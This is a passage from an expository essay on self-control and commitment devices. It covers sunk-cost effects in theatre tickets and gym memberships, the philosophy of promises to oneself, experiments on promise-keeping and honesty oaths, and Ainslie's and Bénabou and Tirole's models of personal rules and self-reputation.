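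- If it goes, its payoff is 80 − 100 − 40 = −60. Buying tickets was the best way to see the game, so it has no regret and the total is −60.

The family goes if r is above one half. It accepts a further loss of 20 to avoid a regret of 40. Cheaper tickets would give the family less reason to go. If they had cost 10, r would have to be above 2.

Eyster also asks whether the family should have bought the tickets. If r is 1, the family will go whatever the weather. A family that knows this expects to gain 40 if the weather is fine and lose 60 if it snows, so it should buy only if the chance of snow is at most 40 per cent. A naive family thinks it would stay at home in the snow without regret and lose only 40, so it buys at any chance of snow up to 50 per cent. At 45 per cent, it expects to gain 4 but will lose 5, on average.

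Unlike Nozick's concert-goer, this family has no problem with self-control. When it bought the tickets, it would not have wanted to drive through a snowstorm. The wish not to waste money gets the concert-goer to do what she had planned, but it makes the family do something it never wanted to do.

Wanting past choices to look right can also keep people from starting something worthwhile. Eyster describes an experiment in which 120 students imagined deciding whether to join a frequent-flyer programme before a trip. Some read that if they had joined at the start of the year, they would have had 15,500 miles after the trip, while others read that they would have had 7,500. On a scale from 0 to 10, the first group rated their chances of joining now at 5.63 and the second group at 7.45. Joining now would have shown the first group how big a mistake they had made by not joining earlier. Someone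 who has put off exercise for years may have the same reason for not starting.

### Theatre tickets and other evidence

Arkes and Blumer tested whether the price people paid for a season ticket affected their attendance at the Ohio University Theater. The first 60 people who asked for a season ticket paid either the normal price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8, according to a random order drawn up beforehand. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who bought tickets as couples, and counted how many tickets the other 54 used.

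| Price paid | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $13 | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $8 | 3.29 | 2.18 |

Eyster calls this the most convincing single experiment on sunk costs, but the result is fragile. The people who paid full price used significantly more tickets than the others only in the first half of the season, and only by one-tailed tests, which test for a difference in one direction. The overall analysis found no significant effect of price. Those who paid $8 also went almost as often as those who paid $13, although they stood to waste much less money.

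If the difference is real, it is relevant to Steele's distinction, because a wish to finish what they had started does not explain why subscribers who paid more went more often. All of them had begun the same season of plays. Such a wish also does not explain the answers to one of Arkes and Blumer's questionnaires, in which students imagined that they had bought a $100 ski trip and a $50 ski trip for the same weekend. The students were told to suppose that they would enjoy the cheaper trip more, but 33 of the 61 chose the expensive one.

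The magazine Nautilus reports that a large consortium of researchers has since replicated ten psychological findings, including the sunk-cost effect. This makes the general tendency more credible, but it does not show that a payment can influence attendance for months.

Eyster also cites a study by Camerer and Weber of American professional basketball, in which teams take turns to choose new players. Players chosen ten places earlier got about 200 more minutes on court over the season, even after the researchers allowed for how well they played. The difference was much smaller for players who had moved to another team. This fits Doody's and Eyster's accounts, since the new team had no choice of its own to justify. However, the original team may simply have overrated the player at first and been slow to change its opinion.

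### How the pull of a payment fades

By the second half of the theatre season, six to nine months after people bought their tickets, the price no longer made a significant difference to attendance. In *Payment Depreciation*, Gourville and Soman (1998) studied purchases that people pay for long before they receive the benefit, and argued that the payment's influence fades over time. *Feel the Pain*, a summary of their work in The Wilson Quarterly, reports that health club members who pay once a year exercise most in the months just after paying, while those who pay monthly go more regularly. Among people who had paid in advance for all four plays in a series, the no-show rate was 21.5 per cent.

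People may also stop feeling pressure to use what they paid for once they have had their money's worth. In an experiment by Dick and Lord that Eyster describes, 80 business students chose repeatedly between shops. One shop was worth 20 points more per visit than the next best, but half the students had to pay a single fee of 100 points to use it. The researchers later announced that this shop had become no better than its nearest rival. When the announcement came after two rounds, students who had paid the fee used the shop 6.25 times in the last eight rounds, compared with 4.65 for the others. When it came after six rounds, by which time the extra points had covered the fee, the two groups used the shop about equally often. People can get their money's worth from a gym membership long before it expires, but not from a concert ticket before the concert.

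In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, the economists DellaVigna and Malmendier followed 7,752 members of three New England health clubs for about three years. Members could pay by the month, pay for a year in advance or, at two of the clubs, buy ten visits for $100. Those who chose a monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid over $17 a visit, when they could have paid $10 a visit with the ten-visit pass, and lost about $600 each over their memberships.

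A sophisticated member might choose a flat fee on purpose, because each visit is then free and the price of a visit can't put her off on the day. DellaVigna and Malmendier consider this explanation but think that overconfidence fits the data better. Users predicted 9.5 visits a month and made 4.17. At 9.5 visits, an $85 monthly fee would have been slightly cheaper than using the pass. Members also waited more than two months after their last visit before cancelling, which someone using the fee to get herself to the gym would have no reason to do. Pressure from sales staff could also explain most of the results.

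Paying in advance may still have affected attendance in this study. Members who went four times a month might have gone only twice if they had paid for each visit. Those who paid for a year went slightly more often than those who paid monthly, 4.4 times a month versus 4.0, but the keenest members tended to choose the annual contract. Attendance also declined among monthly members, who made a new payment every month, so the fading influence of a single payment can't be the only reason people stop going.

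### When paying early is worth it

How much the concert-goer should hate waste depends on what might keep her at home. A week ahead, she wants to go if the effort will be less than 20. On the night, she goes only if the effort is less than 10 plus the amount by which an unused ticket would bother her. If that amount is 2.5, she goes when she is tired and the effort is 12, but stays in when snow raises it to 22. If it is 15, she goes even in the snow, like Thaler's family. If it is only 1, she stays in even when she is only tired, and the ticket has cost her 3 for nothing. A forfeit of 1 would not have got her out either, but she would have lost only 1.

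She also has to decide when to pay. If she waits until the night of the concert, she will be too tired to want a ticket, but if she pays months in advance, she may no longer care about the money by then. Paying for each concert a few days beforehand would avoid both problems. The Wilson Quarterly's summary recommends something similar for health insurers, who could encourage check-ups by showing customers how much of their flat fee pays for check-ups. A country club that wants fewer golfers in summer should instead collect its fees long before the season.

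Past spending can even make a person abandon a project that needs several payments. Eyster reports an experiment by Heath in which people had invested $6.58 and then learnt that they needed to put in another $1.55 to get a return of $6.66. Finishing would have left them $5.11 better off than stopping, but 58 per cent refused. In a control group that had not made the first investment, nobody refused the same offer. The refusals make sense if people compared the return with the $8.13 they would have spent in total. Someone who pays a large sum at the start to make sure she finishes a course may therefore be more likely to drop out if an unexpected fee arrives.

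A ticket is also a poor bet for someone who doubts that it will get her to go. A week ahead, the concert-goer values going at 4, and she pays 3 for the ticket whether she goes or not, so buying it is worthwhile only if she is more than 75 per cent likely to go. At a price of 1, anything above 25 per cent would be enough, but she would also find a cheap ticket easier to waste.

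## Promises, oaths and vows

The concert-goer who expects to be too tired on the night could promise a friend that they will meet at the hall. She loses nothing by promising unless she breaks her word, and the friend will notice if she does. People also try to bind themselves by taking vows or making promises to themselves, but philosophers have long doubted that a promise to oneself can create an obligation.

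### Who holds the claim and who can cancel it

Someone who intends to go to a concert owes nobody her attendance and can drop the intention by changing her mind. A *promise* gives another person, the promisee, a claim to what the promisor has said she will do. The promisee can give up this claim, which philosophers call releasing the promisor, but the promisor cannot release herself.

In Roman Catholic teaching, a *vow* is a promise made to God, and the Church can sometimes dispense a person from it. Many secular vows, such as a vow never to drink again, are not made to anyone. In *On the Rationality of Vow-Making* (2019), the philosopher Alida Liberman treats vows as resolutions without exceptions or excusing conditions. On her account, illness or bad luck might excuse someone from an ordinary resolution but not from a vow.

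An *oath* backs a statement or a promise by invoking a god, or something else the speaker reveres. In ancient Greece, people expected the gods to punish anyone who swore falsely. An oath gives the speaker a further reason to keep a promise, but the promise is still owed to the person it was made to.

| Commitment | Who holds the claim | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Nobody | The agent |
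| Promise to another person | The promisee | The promisee |
| Promise to oneself | The agent, if anyone | The agent, if anyone |
| Religious vow | God | In some traditions, a religious authority |
| Secular vow with no recipient | Nobody | Nobody, by its own terms |
| Oath backing a promise | The promisee | The promisee, unless the oath adds a duty to a god |

Everyday usage is looser. Spouses who exchange wedding vows also make promises to each other, and the "honesty oaths" that researchers test are often plain declarations.

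### What a friend adds to a plan

On the night, the concert-goer values going at −2 and staying in at 0, so she keeps her promise to go only if breaking it would lower the value of staying in by more than 2. Suppose that letting her friend down would lower it by 1.5, even if the friend never found out why she stayed away. The friend is also a witness, and losing her good opinion would lower it by another 1. Staying in is then worth −2.5, so the concert-goer goes. If she could convincingly claim to be ill, she would keep her friend's good opinion, staying in would be worth −1.5, and she would stay in.

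To drop the plan without breaking her word, the concert-goer also has to ring her friend and get the friend's consent. If the friend says she doesn't mind, both deterrents disappear. The concert-goer should therefore choose a friend who wants company, not one who would be just as happy to stay at home.

Carrillo and Dewatripont show that an agent can gain even from a promise it knows it will partly break. Suppose a musician with β = 0.5 plans a day of practice. Each hour will be worth 1 to her later, and x hours will take x²/20 in effort on the day. Beforehand she would like to practise for 10 hours, but on the day she would stop after 5. She can promise a friend a number of hours, and falling s hours short will later lose her s²/20 in the friend's respect. The table gives the net value of each promise as she sees it beforehand, leaving out the factor β, which applies equally to every term.

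| Hours promised | Hours practised | Net value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 6 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 3.89 |

Her best promise is 8 hours, although she knows she will do only 6. If she promised 10, she would work slightly more, but the loss of respect would outweigh the gain.

The musician always falls a little short because this friend hardly minds the first missing hour. If she lost 1 in value for every missing hour, she could promise 10 hours and practise all 10, for a net value of 5. A friend who takes small lapses seriously is therefore more useful to her than one who objects only to large ones.

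Carrillo and Dewatripont also ask why breaking a promise should harm the person who made it if the other person could see it coming. In their model, a seller promises to deliver goods of a certain quality, and a buyer prepares to use them. The seller loses if the quality is lower than the buyer has prepared for. A buyer who knows how hard the seller finds the work will prepare for the quality he will deliver, so his promise changes nothing. If she doesn't know, a seller who finds the work hard can make the same promise as one who finds it easy. She may then prepare for better goods than the first seller would otherwise have made, so he works harder to avoid falling too far short.

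By this reasoning, a promise to oneself has less effect. A person usually knows how hard she finds a task, so she has little reason to prepare for more than she is going to do.

### The release objection to self-promises

Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that a sovereign is not subject to his own laws, because whoever can bind can also release, and so someone who is bound only to himself is not bound. Applied to promises, the argument runs as follows:

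1. A promise binds the promisor by giving the promisee a claim.
2. The promisee can waive that claim whenever she chooses.
3. When someone makes a promise to herself, she is both promisor and promisee.
4. She can therefore waive the claim whenever she chooses.
5. A promise does not bind someone who can cancel it whenever she chooses.
6. A promise to oneself therefore does not bind.

Since 4 and 6 follow from the other steps, anyone who thinks that self-promises bind has to reject 1, 2, 3 or 5.

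Janis Schaab (2021), in *On the Supposed Incoherence of Obligations to Oneself*, rejects the idea behind step 5, arguing that a person can violate an obligation even when she has the power to release herself from it. If the concert-goer stays away without asking her friend to release her, she breaks her promise even if the friend would have agreed. Similarly, a smoker who has promised herself to quit may light a cigarette without first deciding that the promise no longer holds. She may even think she has no good reason to cancel it.

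People do seem to break promises to themselves, although one might object that anyone about to break such a promise would cancel it first. They often feel that they have let themselves down, which would make no sense if they had released themselves beforehand. But even if Schaab is right that such a promise can bind, it gives an earlier self limited protection. In the 16-or-30 example, Monday's self wants a promise that will stop Tuesday's self from taking the 16. If Tuesday's self sincerely cancels the promise and then takes the 16, it has done nothing wrong, but Monday's plan still fails.

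Step 2 may also be too strong. A release normally counts only if the promisee gives it freely and knows what she is giving up. If the concert-goer got her friend drunk and then asked to be let off, the friend's agreement would hardly count. A defender of self-promises could say the same of someone who releases herself during a craving. The person making the promise could also build in a condition, such as that she may cancel it only after a night's sleep. This works like Schelling's rule about giving notice before a relapse, provided that she can't waive the condition as easily as the promise. Neither reply covers an agent that is calm and simply values the 16 above the 30.

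Another reply is that the promisor and promisee are different temporal selves, so step 3 is false. Monday's self made the promise and holds the claim, and Tuesday's self has to keep it. Monday's self is no longer around to release Tuesday's self, so Tuesday's self cannot get out of the promise by changing its mind.

Treating Monday's self and Tuesday's self as separate makes the promise harder to cancel, but it becomes unclear why Tuesday's self should owe anything. One person cannot normally create a debt for another by promising on her behalf. If the selves are separate enough that Tuesday's cannot waive Monday's claim, they also seem too separate for Monday's to commit Tuesday's. A defender of this view might compare them to successive governments, which inherit their predecessors' treaties, but the claim under a treaty belongs to another country, which can still agree to change the terms.

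The reply also makes the promise too rigid. If the worker with the insolvent pension fund had promised herself that she would keep paying into it, her earlier self could not release her. The defender has to add that a promise lapses when the earlier self would have wanted it to, but then only the later self can judge what the earlier self would have wanted.

The claim could instead belong to a future self. The worker might owe her contributions to herself at 70, who cannot release her from the promise when she is 40. This view fits saving for old age better than it fits promises about matters that will be over in a week. It also makes the promise less important, because if she owes her older self a decent income, she probably owed it before she promised anything.

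Finally, one could reject step 1 and say that a promise to oneself binds without giving anyone a claim. The objection would no longer apply, but the promise would then be a kind of resolution, and one would have to explain what it adds to an intention of the sort Bratman describes.

Allen Habib, Connie Rosati and Jorah Dannenberg have also defended promises to oneself. Dannenberg's *Promising Ourselves, Promising Others* (2015) discusses the worry that wanting to bind oneself by promise reveals an unflattering lack of self-trust. An agent whose preferences reverse is right to distrust itself, and a sophisticated agent would do so. The more serious difficulty is that the future self it distrusts would have to decide whether to cancel the promise.

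### Parfit's Russian nobleman

Hedden's example of the nobleman who gives money to opposing causes is based on a story in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia is going to inherit large estates. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist.

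In middle age he asks her to revoke the document. A promisee can ordinarily release the promisor, and she made the promise to him. But she may feel that she made it to the young man she married, and that the middle-aged man cannot release her on the young man's behalf. Parfit thinks this view is understandable.

This story avoids one difficulty with self-promises because the wife made the promise herself, so nobody has to explain how she inherited an obligation from someone else. If Hedden is right that a person's time-slices relate to each other much as different people do, it is even easier to see why the older man cannot release her, since one person cannot waive another's claim.

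That does not settle whether the young man had any authority over the older one. If they are different enough to prevent a release, the land will belong to the older man when the document takes effect, so the young man would be giving away someone else's inheritance. If they are the same person, he had the right to give the land away, but he can also release his wife from her promise later. As with the self-promise, the arrangement requires the two to be the same person for the gift to be valid and different people for the wife's promise to stay binding.

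Suppose instead that the young nobleman is a reactionary who fears becoming more generous. He signs a document to keep the land from the peasants, and his wife promises not to let him revoke it. At 45 he has become a socialist and begs her to let him give the land away. If earlier selves had authority simply because they came first, she would have just as strong a reason to refuse as in the original case. Someone who thinks she should refuse in the original case but agree in this one is probably judging by which cause is better.

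Another problem is that the nobleman has more than two selves. Suppose he was a monarchist at 15, a socialist at 25 and a conservative at 45. If the earlier self takes priority, the boy's views override the young man's. The young man might instead take priority because he is more sincere or better informed, but the older man could have those advantages too. The older man may have seen land given to peasants on a neighbouring estate and concluded that it did them no good. The young man would presumably have wanted to know this, but he told his wife to treat any later change of mind as corruption.

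The nobleman's wife has a reason to keep her promise because she made it and her husband relied on it when arranging his affairs. She may also owe something to her husband as he is now. Neither reason depends on a general rule that earlier selves take priority over later ones. The nobleman binds his older self mainly through the document and his wife's conscience. If she had refused to promise, his own conviction would not have given him the same power.

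### Why people keep promises to one another

Economists have tested whether people keep promises because they feel obliged to, because someone witnessed the promise, or because the promisee expects them to. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg argued in 2006 that a promise leads the other person to expect something, and that people keep promises because they would feel guilty about disappointing that expectation. The alternative is that people want to keep their word whatever anyone expects.

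Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, tested whether people keep promises to avoid disappointing others' expectations or because they prefer to keep their word. Pairs of participants exchanged messages, and then some of them were given new partners. A new partner might already have received a promise from someone else, and so might expect to be treated as well as the original partner did. If people only wanted to avoid disappointing expectations, it should not have mattered who had made the promise. Vanberg found that changes in expectations could not account for the effect of promises, and concluded that people have a preference for keeping their word for its own sake.

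Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa (2020), in *Promises and Partner-Switch*, argue that earlier research of this kind is about informal agreements, in which each side commits to the other, not one-sided promises. The distinction matters for promises to oneself because the agent gets no commitment in return. Someone who keeps an agreement partly because her partner also agreed to do something might not feel bound by a promise that only she made.

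Grubiak (2025), in *Promises, image concerns, and excuses*, tested how much promises depend on a witness. Students at the University of East Anglia worked in pairs. Each had to count the ones in 15 small grids of ones and zeros. Those who finished chose between £10 for themselves with nothing for their partner, and £6 each. If the computer cut a student off before she finished, it chose between the two options at random. Some pairs could exchange ready-made messages beforehand, promising to do their best to bring about the equal split.

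In one condition, students had five minutes for the task, far more than they needed, so they could not believably blame the computer if they kept the £10. In the other, the computer could cut them off at any moment, and their partners could not tell whether the student or the computer had made the choice. Students learnt which condition they were in only after they had exchanged messages. The figures exclude the few students whom the computer cut off.

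| | No excuse available | Excuse available |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the equal split, no messages allowed | 20.8% | 18.9% |
| Chose the equal split, messages allowed | 58.7% | 37.9% |
| Broke their word after exchanging promises | 24.2% | 51.1% |

Being able to blame the computer doubled the rate of broken promises, which means many people keep their word partly because someone would notice if they didn't. Even with the excuse, about half kept their promises, and students who could exchange messages chose the equal split twice as often as those who could not. The groups were small. Among students who had exchanged promises, 33 had no excuse and 45 had one.

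Grubiak also tested whether students kept promises to protect their self-image. A student who wanted the £10 but did not want to think of herself as a promise-breaker could have worked slowly and hoped that the computer would make the decision for her. Students with a promise to keep took 103 seconds on average, compared with 102 for those who had exchanged no messages and 111 for a control group whose choice affected only their own pay. Grubiak found no sign of deliberate delay and suggests that the remaining promise-keepers may value keeping their word for its own sake.

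This is only weak evidence that self-image does not matter. Students may have cared about it but known that they could not fool themselves by counting slowly, so they had to keep the promise to go on thinking well of themselves. Grubiak notes that some may also have worked quickly to avoid feeling incompetent at an easy task. This uncertainty about self-image is important for promises to oneself, because the promisor is usually the only witness.

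These experiments make it more plausible that a promise can influence people without a penalty or an audience, but they don't show that a promise to oneself would do so. Even when Grubiak's students had an excuse, breaking a promise left another person without £6. When a dieter breaks a promise to herself, only she loses, and she may forgive herself more easily than she would forgive someone else. The sessions also lasted less than an hour, and the money was as tempting when the students made their promises as when they had to keep them, so the experiment did not test whether a promise can outlast a preference reversal. Testing that would require comparing people who promise themselves something with people who only plan it, and measuring what they do weeks later when nobody is watching.

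### Which honesty oaths work

An oath to be honest comes closer to a promise to oneself, since it often names no promisee and others may be unable to check whether it was kept. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison so far, tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting, reported their income and paid 35 per cent of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross, so they could keep more by reporting less. Compliance is the share of their true income that they reported.

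| Oath | Tax compliance | Participants who were dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| Will provide honest information in this study | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| Swears the same "upon my honor" | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| Will be honest to earn fellow citizens' trust | 82.7% | 28.8% |
| Understands that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| Will be honest when reporting income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |

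Ten of the 21 oaths produced a statistically significant improvement. Swearing on one's honour worked no better than a plain declaration, while oaths that named the exact act that would tempt people worked best. This fits a theory Zickfeld and colleagues discuss, that people cheat as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. Someone who has sworn to be honest "in this study" can tell herself that she mostly was, which is harder after swearing to report one particular sum correctly.

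The effects were modest. The best result among many is probably partly due to luck, and after correcting for this, Zickfeld and colleagues estimated the largest effect at 0.17 standard deviations. Neither experts nor laypeople predicted which oaths would work best, so good intuitions about wording may be rare.

The timing of the oath is more relevant to someone trying to bind a later self. Some participants took it before they started sorting and others just before they reported their income. With the plain oath, compliance was 82.9 per cent in the early group and 87.3 per cent in the late one, compared with about 82 per cent without an oath. But timing made only a small difference across the whole experiment, and Zickfeld and colleagues found that its effect did not vary significantly between oaths, so the figures for the plain oath could be partly chance. If the effect of an oath does fade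 within a single session, oaths will do little to help people keep to a diet or save for a pension.

It made no significant difference whether people ticked a box or typed out the whole oath. One might have expected the extra effort of typing to make them take it more seriously.

### Choosing to make dishonesty impossible

Participants who had sworn to be honest could still lie. In *Commitment To Honesty*, Ojima and Ikeda (2025) gave 2,077 adults in Japan a way to make cheating impossible for themselves. Each played 18 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a computer and earned 6 yen for each win. Players picked a hand in their heads, saw the computer's hand and then reported their own, so they could easily cheat. In some rounds, they could choose to report their hand before seeing the computer's.

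Honest players would win a third of the time. Players who never had the option to commit won 46.7 per cent of their games, and those who had it in every round won 38.1 per cent. The excess over chance was therefore about 64 per cent smaller, at 4.8 percentage points instead of 13.4. Despite its name, this commitment is a precommitment rather than a promise, because nobody can break it. The experiment shows that many people will give up the opportunity to cheat, but it doesn't show that they would have kept a mere promise to be honest.

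Ojima and Ikeda explain the result with a model in which people discount future temptation more than future guilt. Suppose that a player's guilt from cheating would be 1 and his temptation to win the prize is 1.4. Once he has seen the computer's hand, he cheats because the temptation is greater. One screen earlier, he might count the later guilt at 0.9 of its value and the later temptation at only 0.6. The guilt, at 0.9, then outweighs the temptation, at 0.84, so he commits himself. This resembles the reversal in the 16-or-30 example, although only a few seconds separate the two decisions.

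The option reduced cheating most among players who did badly on a test of whether people check the first answer that comes to mind, which fits a self-control explanation. Ojima and Ikeda also considered whether players committed themselves in order to look good to the researchers, and found that the option worked about as well for those who saw false reporting as acceptable within the game as for those who disapproved of it. It may still have worked partly as a reminder to be honest. They did not measure how strongly each player discounted guilt and temptation, so they have not tested the model directly.

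A separate group had the option to commit themselves in only half of the rounds. Players in this group who often declined it also won more when it was unavailable, as one would expect if they were the ones cheating. Players declined more often as the game went on, and declining in one round made them more likely to decline in the next. Refusals rose faster in the group that had the option only half of the time, and its members won 41.4 per cent of the games in which they could have committed themselves. Ojima and Ikeda suggest that the rounds without the option got these players used to cheating.

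## Personal rules and trust in one's own record

In Ojima and Ikeda's experiment, a player who declined to commit himself in one round was more likely to decline in the next. In *Willpower with and without effort*, Ainslie (2021) explains willpower by people's awareness of such patterns in their own behaviour. A dieter knows that one piece of chocolate will barely affect her weight, but she suspects that if she eats it today, she will eat another tomorrow. She therefore treats today's choice as a test case for later ones. In what Ainslie calls intertemporal bargaining, each self resists temptation because it expects later selves to resist only if it does.

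A *personal rule*, such as never eating dessert on a weekday, is a self-imposed policy that treats one choice as standing for a series of similar ones. Unlike a locked account or a forfeit, it doesn't remove any options or attach penalties to them.

### Adding up a series of choices

Suppose the 16-or-30 choice comes up this Tuesday and again next Tuesday. This Tuesday, the agent values this week's 16 at 16 and this week's 30 at 15. It values next week's 16, which is seven days away, at 16/8 = 2, and next week's 30, which is eight days away, at 30/9 = 3.33.

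| This week | Next week | Value this Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the 16 | Takes the 16 | 16 + 2 = 18 |
| Waits for the 30 | Waits for the 30 | 15 + 3.33 = 18.33 |
| Takes the 16 | Waits for the 30 | 16 + 3.33 = 19.33 |
| Waits for the 30 | Takes the 16 | 15 + 2 = 17 |

The agent would take the 16 if it considered this week alone, but it waits if it has to make the same choice in both weeks. Bundling changes the decision because next week's rewards are far enough away for the agent to prefer the larger one. An exponential discounter that prefers the 16 this week also prefers it next week, so bundling would not change its decision.

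The best of the four plans is to take the 16 now and start waiting next week. Ainslie notes that giving in now and waiting from then on is always better than waiting every time, so adding up the rewards is not enough to produce self-control. The agent must also believe that if it gives in today, it will probably give in later too.

In this example, the belief has to be strong. Waiting costs the agent 1 today, and it values patience next week at 3.33 − 2 = 1.33, so it waits only if it believes that doing so raises the chance that it will wait next week by more than 75 percentage points. If the choice comes up for five weeks and today's decision affects all the later ones equally, 32 points are enough, and over ten weeks, 22. A rule about a choice that comes up every week is therefore easier to keep than a rule about one that comes up only twice.

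The agent can allow exceptions and keep the benefit of the rule if the exceptions are rare and easy to recognise. A smoker trying to quit might permit herself a cigarette on her birthday, but if she permits one whenever she has had a hard day, she can expect to count many days as hard. Confidence that no exception will arise can make abstaining easy. Dar and colleagues found that Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath had no urge to smoke then, although they had strong urges on other days. They found the same among flight attendants during flights, but airlines forbid smoking, so that result may show the effect of a ban rather than a personal rule.

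Ainslie finds the clearest sign of this mechanism in relapses. When someone gives in after a period of abstinence, her confidence that she can resist the next temptation falls sharply. In one experiment, alcoholics' craving depended on whether they believed they had drunk alcohol rather than on whether they actually had. This suggests that what a lapse means to a person can matter more than its chemical effects.

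### Whether a forecast gives a reason to wait

One can object that today's choice does not cause next week's. Suppose the agent has a fixed level of willpower that determines what it does on both Tuesdays. Taking the 16 today would then be bad news about next week, but waiting would not make next week go any better. By waiting, the agent would give up a reward it prefers to get better news about itself.

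People sometimes act to produce good evidence about themselves, even when the act can't change what it is evidence of. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) cites an experiment in which George Quattrone and Amos Tversky told people that their tolerance for cold water was a sign of the condition of their hearts. Those who believed that tolerance indicated a healthy heart kept their hands in the water longer, and those who believed the opposite took them out sooner, though neither response could change the condition of their hearts. A personal rule might get some of its strength from the same confusion between giving evidence of a trait and influencing it.

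Ainslie's reply uses a thought experiment by John Monterosso. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette, and an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. Refusing the cigarette then seems pointless. If the angel says instead that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. She has a reason to refuse only if her future smoking is still in doubt. Ainslie concludes that today's choice matters as a precedent.

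The thought experiment shows why a smoker might care about today's cigarette, but a critic can say that it doesn't show she is right to care. To answer the critic, one has to show how the precedent could affect what she does later, and it could do so through her memory of it. Suppose this week's lapse convinces next week's self that it will keep giving in later, whatever it does now. That self then has nothing to gain by waiting, so it takes the 16. The first lapse has helped to cause the second by changing what the agent expects of itself.

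This answers the objection only for agents that are unsure how strong their will is and remember their lapses, because other agents would learn nothing about their will from a lapse.

Nozick offers a different answer in *The Nature of Rationality*. An action can have *symbolic utility*, which is value it gets from what it stands for. If a smoker has adopted a principle against smoking, one cigarette stands for all the others and takes on some of the badness of a lifetime's smoking. Nozick proposes that people judge an action by weighing what it will cause, what it is evidence of and what it symbolises.

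In the two-week example, suppose that today's choice is a sure sign of next week's but does not influence it. Waiting is then worse than giving in by 1 in what it causes and better by 0.33 in what it indicates. An agent that gives equal weight to these two considerations and to symbolic value waits if the symbolic value of waiting exceeds that of giving in by more than 0.67.

Symbolic utility gives the agent a reason to wait that doesn't depend on predicting its later choices. If the angel assures the smoker that she will never smoke after today, then on Ainslie's account she has no reason left to refuse today's cigarette, but on Nozick's she may still refuse because of what smoking it would mean to her. Nozick's account doesn't explain why one cigarette should come to stand for many, though a natural explanation is that people have learnt that one tends to lead to another.

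### Experiments on bundled choices

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested whether people become more patient when they see a choice as part of a series. They first found, for each participant, a pair of sums that produced a preference reversal when the larger sum came six days after the smaller. They then told participants that they would face the same choice five times, ten days apart, and could choose differently each time. Bénabou and Tirole report that 33 per cent now chose to wait for the larger sum.

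When the experimenters suggested that today's choice was the best indication of how a participant would choose every time, 46 per cent waited. The sample was too small to show that the suggestion made a difference. When participants had to make one choice for all five payments, 84 per cent waited.

The gap between 33 and 84 per cent fits the arithmetic of the 16-or-30 example. Participants who made a single choice for the whole series could not give in now and wait later, so they only had to add up the rewards. Those who were free to choose each time also had to believe that today's choice was evidence of how they would choose later, and most either did not believe this or did not act on it.

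Ainslie and Monterosso reported a similar effect in rats in 2003. The eight rats chose a larger, delayed amount of sugar water over a smaller, immediate one more often when each choice determined three deliveries in a row instead of one. The rats could not change their choice between deliveries, so the experiment is comparable to the one in which 84 per cent of people waited. The result supports the claim that adding up delayed rewards makes an animal more patient, but it does not show that rats treat their choices as precedents.

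Other evidence for the precedent effect is thin. Magen and Gross found that people resisted a temptation in the laboratory more often when they thought of it as a test of willpower. Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann had 200 adults do a long, boring task twice, a week apart. Beforehand, they asked the participants how much they expected to revise their predictions about the second task after seeing how they did on the first. The participants showed little awareness that they would learn much about the second task from the first. Ainslie objects that nobody had told them to control themselves, so they probably did not regard their predictions as resolutions. He also admits that the experiments on bundling, which used short series and small rewards, have not had dramatic results.

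### How a lapse damages confidence

Bénabou and Tirole show how an agent that reasons correctly about its own behaviour could still have a reason to avoid setting a bad precedent. In their model, the agent does not know how strong its will is until it faces a craving, and afterwards it remembers only what it did, not what the craving was like. It therefore has to rely on its *self-reputation*, which is its belief about its own reliability based on its past conduct. They cite evidence that people are bad at recalling how strong past pain, hunger and cravings were, and that people like to remember themselves as stronger than they were.

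In an example with made-up numbers, a smoker decides on each of two mornings whether to try to go without cigarettes that day. If she doesn't try, she gets an immediate benefit of 4, but temptation makes it feel like 8. If she tries but gives in during the afternoon, the day is worth 7. If she lasts until evening, she gains 17 and loses 6 to a craving, for a net value of 11.

Apart from the craving, holding out in the afternoon is worth 10 more to a smoker than giving in. A strong-willed smoker gives the craving its true weight of 6, so she holds out. A weak-willed smoker feels it as 12 and gives in if she is thinking only about that day.

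We can work backwards from the second day. A weak-willed smoker who tries that day will give in, because there is no future to protect. If p is the smoker's confidence that she is strong-willed, trying is worth 11p + 7(1 − p) to her that morning. She tries only if this is at least 8, which requires p to be at least one quarter.

On the first afternoon, a weak-willed smoker loses 12 − 10 = 2 by holding out. But if she gives in and remembers it the next day, she will know that her will is weak, so she won't try and will get 4 instead of 7. Today she does not feel tomorrow morning's temptation, so she regards this as a loss of 3. Because 3 is more than 2, she holds out if doing so ensures that she will try again tomorrow. The table shows how her behaviour depends on her initial confidence, assuming that she always remembers a lapse.

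| Initial confidence that she is strong-willed | Chance that a weak-willed smoker holds out on day 1 | Confidence after holding out | Chance that she tries on day 2 after holding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 25% | 67% |
| 20% | 75% | 25% | 67% |
| 40% | 100% | 40% | 100% |

A weak-willed smoker who starts out 20 per cent confident that her will is strong cannot hold out every time. If she did, a successful day would be no evidence of a strong will, so her confidence would stay at 20 per cent and she would not try the next day. If she holds out 75 per cent of the time, a successful first day raises her confidence to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 25 per cent, just enough for her to consider trying again.

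The smoker's actual willpower is the same in every row, so the differences come only from her confidence. The model also works with only two days. Unlike the patient plan for the fruit tree, it needs no threat from later selves, because a lapse changes what she believes about herself.

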